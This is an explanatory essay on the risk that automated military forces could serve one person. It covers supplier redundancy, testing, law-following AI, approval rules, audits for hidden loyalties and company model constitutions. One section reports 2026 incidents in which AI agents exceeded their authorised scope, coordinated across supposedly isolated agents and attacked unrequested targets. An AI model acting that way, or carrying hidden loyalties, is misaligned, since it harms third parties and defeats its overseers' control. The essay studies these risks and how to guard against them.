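| One system | 1 day in 100 | 1 day in 100 |
| Two systems | 1 day in 50 | 1 day in 10,000 |
| Four systems | 1 day in about 1,700 | 1 day in 100 million |

A second supplier nearly eliminates the risk of total failure, but it doubles the number of days on which half the force stops. Four suppliers give good protection against both. The benefit disappears if all the systems depend on the same satellites, chips or underlying AI model. A ruler who worries only about breakdowns might settle for two suppliers, but two gave poor protection against a coup in the earlier example, so a ruler who also worries about coups would need several more.

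A large advantage of shared software is that a single correction repairs every machine, whereas nobody can retrain a hundred thousand soldiers overnight. The US Army had written a fix for the Patriot before the attack on Dhahran, but it arrived there the day after. Much depends on whether the owner or the enemy finds a fault first. An enemy who found it first could wait and use it at the start of an offensive, when losing a few hours would matter most.

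### Behaviour that nobody ordered

In 2026 leading AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own, exceeded their authorised scope in tests and on real networks. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that some 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The Next Web reported in September that the UK AI Security Institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with its hacking safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model carried out an unrequested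 attack on targets outside its task. None of these systems controlled a weapon, and a drone that can only recognise tanks and steer towards them could do nothing similar. The incidents matter more for future forces in which such agents plan operations or direct other machines, because they show that developers can't yet rely on the limits they set and that many agents may cross those limits together.

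Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and another judge suggested in May that AI's unpredictability and distrust of the vendor might justify the Pentagon's decision. But Judge Lin found that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. If so, changing suppliers would end the contract dispute but wouldn't make the AI more predictable.

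Testing can't easily rule out rare errors. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a mistake, its owner can be about 95 percent confident that it errs less than once in 1,000 decisions. A force that makes 10,000 decisions a day could still get nearly ten of them wrong. To be as confident about a rate of one in a million, the owner would need about three million tests without a mistake. The tests also have to resemble the fighting, and an enemy will look for conditions that the testers left out.

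### Would soldiers be more dependable?

Soldiers also fail their rulers. In 1917 mutinies spread through nearly half of the French army's divisions, and many Ukrainian soldiers are now absent without leave. People also leak secrets, as the American airman Jack Teixeira did when he posted classified documents about Ukraine in an online chat group. Private suppliers of soldiers can be far more dangerous than a satellite company. In June 2023 fighters from Wagner, the mercenary company that Russia had relied on to take Bakhmut, occupied the army's headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow before turning back.

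Human armies, however, usually weaken more gradually, and often with some warning. Deserters leave over months, and officers can see morale falling. A software fault can stop an automated force that was working an hour earlier, though its owner may get it back the same day. In a long war, such failures might be easier to tolerate than the decline of a human army, but a ruler facing a crowd or a coup may not have a day to wait for repairs.

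Backups reduce most of these dangers if the owner can afford them. Poland uses several military and commercial satellite systems besides Starlink. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, told Reuters that a country wants the best product at the best price in peacetime but duplicated systems in wartime. Ukraine has been looking for alternatives, and Taiwan is developing its own network, partly because Musk has large business interests in China. But a backup may not be as good as Starlink, whose nearest competitor, OneWeb, had only about 650 satellites in 2025.

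A state could also own its AI models, or run ones that developers have published for anyone to download. No company could withdraw either kind. But few governments could afford to train a leading model, and a downloaded one would fall behind unless its developer kept publishing new versions. State ownership would strengthen the ruler against companies and remove one of the few outsiders able to refuse him. He would still need engineers who understood the system, and if there were only a handful, each would be harder to replace than a colonel.

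The most reliable backup against a fault that stops every machine is an army that can fight without machines. Such an army is expensive, because soldiers have to keep practising skills they seldom use. A ruler who had automated his forces to avoid depending on his officers would have to bring them back to maintain this backup, and they would have the most power over him when the machines failed.

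## What rules could stop automated forces from serving one person?

Soldiers kept as a backup would have a legal duty to refuse certain orders, which no machine in service has. Most proposals for preventing one person from controlling automated forces try either to reproduce that duty in software or to find a substitute for it.

### What soldiers have to refuse

Under military law, soldiers must generally assume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal. This is the rule in the US Manual for Courts-Martial, and a soldier who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful can go to prison. The Nuremberg judges held in 1946 that following orders did not excuse an atrocity but could justify a lighter sentence. Under the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court, soldiers charged with war crimes can still cite an order in their defense if they were legally bound to follow it,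 but only if they didn't know it was unlawful and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

Soldiers and police have only sometimes fulfilled this duty to refuse illegal orders. On 29 October 1956 an Israeli border police battalion imposed a curfew on several Arab villages, with orders to shoot anyone found outside, while many villagers were still at work and had not heard of it. At Kafr Qasim the police killed nearly 50 people on their way home. Officers in neighbouring villages had the same order but let people through. The Israeli court that tried the killers wrote that a manifestly illegal order has a black flag flying over it, but all the convicted men were free by 1960. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers. A few men refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh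 Thompson, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and got the villagers out.

Nobody knows how often the duty to refuse unlawful orders has worked, because an officer who quietly ignores an order may leave no trace, while a massacre leaves graves and sometimes leads to a trial. The famous cases therefore probably make the duty look less effective than it is.

The duty to refuse illegal orders also works better against atrocities than against coups. Guarding a gate or occupying a television station is not a crime in itself, and a soldier may not know what the order is for. In August 1991 officers of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev soon collapsed. But that order was unusually easy to recognise as wrong, because an assault would have meant killing many people in the crowd outside. Even reminding troops of the duty can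 be controversial. When six Democratic members of the US Congress did so in a November 2025 video, President Trump accused them of sedition.

### Software that follows the law

Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose the most direct substitute in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want AI systems in government to be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and to refuse orders that would break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They think language models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so it is no longer necessary to translate a few laws into computer code, as earlier scholars imagined. They would place legal duties directly on the AI system, much as the law places duties on companies.

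Forethought recommends that developers write a similar rule into the documents that set out how their models should behave. It adds that AI systems doing AI research should refuse to plant hidden loyalties in the next model. It also describes a scenario in which an army under pressure from a rival trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. In some circumstances the robots then carry out the head of state's illegal orders.

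A model that put the law first would still make mistakes. Suppose an army gives 1,000 lawful orders for every illegal one, and its model catches 90 percent of illegal orders but wrongly refuses 1 percent of lawful ones. It would refuse about 11 lawful orders for each illegal one it caught, and generals would not tolerate that for long. The rule works much better if it covers only orders to use force against the country's own institutions. If one in five of those were illegal, the same model would correctly refuse 18 of every 100 such orders and wrongly refuse about one.

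A plotter could also misuse a model without changing its principles, by giving it false information. A soldier at the door of parliament can see that the people inside are elderly legislators, but a model may have only the information headquarters gives it about who is in the building.

The law may also support the ruler. The German parliament passed the Enabling Act in March 1933, after the Nazis had arrested or intimidated many of its members, and the act let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. Software that followed German statutes would have obeyed him from then on, unless it had also rejected the vote as invalid.

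### Approval by several officials

A government could require several people to approve certain orders before the machines would act. American missile crews already need two officers to launch, so that neither can start a war alone. But this rule doesn't restrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone's consent, and the officers check only that the order is authentic.

Suppose five officials vote on any use of automated forces inside the country. An independent official approves an illegal order with probability 0.3, and one the president hand-picked approves it with probability 0.8. In a real emergency, each official has a 0.9 probability of being reachable and approving. The table assumes that they decide separately.

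| Approvals needed | Lawful order in a real emergency passes | Illegal order passes, independent officials | Illegal order passes, hand-picked officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 16% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 3% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.2% | 33% |

Requiring more signatures helps, but the result also depends on who chooses the officials. If three of five must approve, an unlawful order would pass 16 percent of the time with independent officials and 94 percent of the time with loyal ones. Requiring all five to approve protects better against a loyal panel, but would also block two in five lawful orders. The independent officials would have to be people the president doesn't control, such as a judge or the leader of the opposition, and a plotter would try to arrest them first.

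### Limits on what one person commands

Forethought also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. If an army had 20 automated units and a coup needed five, limiting each commander to four would force any commander planning a coup to recruit a partner, who might report the plot.

The limit does little about a head of state who commands all the generals, unless some units answer to somebody else. American states have a version of this, because governors normally command the National Guard, the part-time force each state raises. But in June 2025 President Trump took command of California's Guard over its governor's objection, and the litigation lasted for months. Such a transfer also depends on whether the soldiers accept it, whereas transferring machines might need only a change in the list of people whose orders they accept, unless the governor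 held a key of his own.

### Several suppliers, outside audits and a minimum of soldiers

Forethought wants armies to buy AI from several independent providers. American policy now favors this too, but to avoid dependence on any one vendor. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, requires the security agencies to bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors. They must also make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter a system that troops rely on without the government's knowledge and approval, and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year. But if the government dropped every supplier that set conditions, it could end up with models from several companies that would all assist a coup.

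Forethought recommends that several independent groups try to make the AI models misbehave, and that auditors examine the training data and code for hidden loyalties. The auditors would also have to confirm that the machines run the version they examined, for example by comparing a digital fingerprint of the files. Otherwise, a plotter could pass the audit and then install a different version.

A recent American audit suggests that effective rules are a long way off. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, questioned officials on 10 of the more than 300 military projects that use AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, which date from 2021 and are not binding. Three didn't know whether anyone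 would monitor the system once it was in use. The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its 10 posts. The auditors relied on what officials told them, so they checked only paperwork and management, which is much easier than finding a hidden loyalty inside a model.

The remaining proposal is to keep some human soldiers alongside the machines, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend. These soldiers could restrain a coup as well as a war. Legislatures could set a minimum number by law. The US Congress already sets the size of the forces every year. The minimum would need to include people who can stop the machines, such as the operators, the crews who arm and charge them, and the guards at the control centres, because 100,000 soldiers in depots and kitchens would not stop an automated brigade. Keeping these people need not cost much. In the earlier staffing example, watching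 the robots took only 150 of the 700 people needed per thousand.

The choice of operators matters as much as their number. If 50 out of 1,000 operators would obey an illegal order, a president who knew their names could staff two crews of ten entirely from that group. A random draw of 20 would include one of them on average. Drawing crews by lot is an easy protection, though an army would lose some of the skill that crews build by working together for years.

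### One disputed decree, six designs

Suppose a president declares an emergency at 10 p.m., says that armed conspirators have got into parliament, and orders the automated forces to close the building until morning. The constitution lets him declare emergencies and lets a majority of parliament end them, but it doesn't cover closing the building. The constitutional court can't meet until the next day. The president may be lying about the conspirators.

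| Design | What the machines do | If he is lying | If he is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They obey the head of state | Close the building | Members can't vote, and the coup probably succeeds | Guards arrive in time |
| They refuse only manifestly illegal orders | Close the building but won't shoot members | The coup may succeed without a shot | Guards arrive in time |
| They judge legality themselves | Probably refuse | The coup fails, unless false evidence convinces them | The conspirators have the night to themselves |
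| They need the speaker and a judge to approve | Wait | The coup fails, unless he controls or forges the approvals | Help is late, or never comes if the speaker is a hostage |
| Five commands use five different models | Some go and others refuse | A stand-off, perhaps with fighting | A partial response |
| People operate them, drawn by lot | Go if enough operators agree | Depends on what the operators can see | Guards probably arrive, perhaps late |

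An audit decides nothing that night. It could only have warned beforehand how the machines would respond.

The first design, in which machines obey every order, would make a coup easier. Under the third, machines judge legality for themselves, which takes a decision away from an elected leader and gives it to the software, and so in part to whoever trained it. Hegseth made a narrower version of this objection when he complained that Anthropic wanted a veto over the military. The second design looks like a compromise and closely copies the law for soldiers, but it shares that law's weakness, because an order to close a building doesn't look like a crime even when it is part of a coup.

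An automated system might reasonably have the power to refuse an order and report it, but not to resist by force. If it refuses and stays in its depot, the president can still send police or soldiers, whereas a system that went out to arrest him would be carrying out a coup of its own. A system limited in this way couldn't protect parliament from other units.

Lawmakers could also bar automated forces from going near parliament, the courts or the election commission without that body's consent. This rule would need little judgement, because machines can check their location more reliably than they can check whether a decree is valid. Each body would then need its own guards, and the barrier would last only as long as nobody changed the software. The Chinese manufacturer DJI built such barriers into its civilian drones to keep them away from airports, but in January 2025 it replaced them in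 the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

### Current rules on choosing targets

Most rules that exist or are close to adoption deal with human control over individual attacks. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2012, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and makes senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These officials all work for the defence secretary, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. In June, Trump ordered an update to the directive by 3 September 2026, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished it. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine accepts that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", NDTV reported. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

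Congress may write the directive's standard into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would require that people be able to supervise, interrupt and manually take over the weapons, and that the weapons record how they selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also set up a register of failures and near misses and ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The systems would have to comply with international law, rules of engagement, treaties and Pentagon policy. The US Constitution, which a president would be most likely to break in a coup, isn't on that list. The records would help investigators, but the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

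The bill may not pass in this form. The House approved its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate had not taken up the committee's bill by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass a compromise by 3 January 2027, the next Congress will have to start again, with Democrats in control of both houses after November's election. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the proposal behind the AI provisions, is in line to chair the Senate committee. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support safeguards, since none of them knows who will hold power next, and the change of control in Congress illustrates that uncertainty.

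The international talks are further behind. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and all 128 members must agree, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some countries rejected even the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules within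 a year, called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on any that target people.

Agreeing on a definition of autonomous weapons will be hard. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) notes that many drones in Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres, after a person has picked the target. At the talks in 2018, China favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once launched, that killed indiscriminately and that taught themselves new behaviour. Few armies would want such a weapon. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

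None of these rules would do much to stop a coup. A president whose hand-picked crews approved every shot would satisfy any requirement for human control. The UN convention also excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so a new agreement under it might not cover robots on the streets of a capital unless its drafters said so.

### Current rules on who gives the orders

Rules about command are fewer, and most of them strengthen the person at the top. Trump's memorandum requires AI systems that "respect the chain of command". It defines the chain as the line of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", which seems to exclude a coup, but it doesn't say who decides what is lawful in disputed cases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the memorandum places accountability for AI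 inside the chain of command and not with an outside regulator. The memorandum's ban on companies disabling military systems would rule out a lock if a company held the key, but it would not stop Congress from giving a key to a court.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring robotic forces closer together, which runs against Forethought's limit. But it is meant mainly to develop and supply those forces, so its commander would not necessarily direct them in battle. The Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander, and the broad budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. However, the memo that Vincent obtained says the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

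In China, an AI system that strictly followed the law would obey one person, Xi Jinping. The constitution makes the chairman of the Central Military Commission responsible for the commission's work, the Communist Party demands the army's absolute loyalty, and Xi leads both the commission and the party.

The most direct rules against helping one person seize power come from companies. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or political control. Anthropic reasons that such seizures used to need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse, and that an AI system's refusal could serve the same purpose. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether the power stays subject to courts, elections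 and a free press, and whether the action is open or depends on concealment. These criteria leave Claude more discretion than a rule about legality would, and they offer more protection where the law favors the ruler. OpenAI's published rules also forbid using its models to undermine people's participation in civic life.

Anthropic's absolute ban covers only flagrant cases, so the disputed decree might fall outside it and leave Claude to weigh the arguments. The constitution applies only to the models Anthropic offers generally, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A government could ask for a model with different rules, or buy one from a company that has none. Company rules will start to matter for armed forces when models that understand orders also pass them on to weapons.
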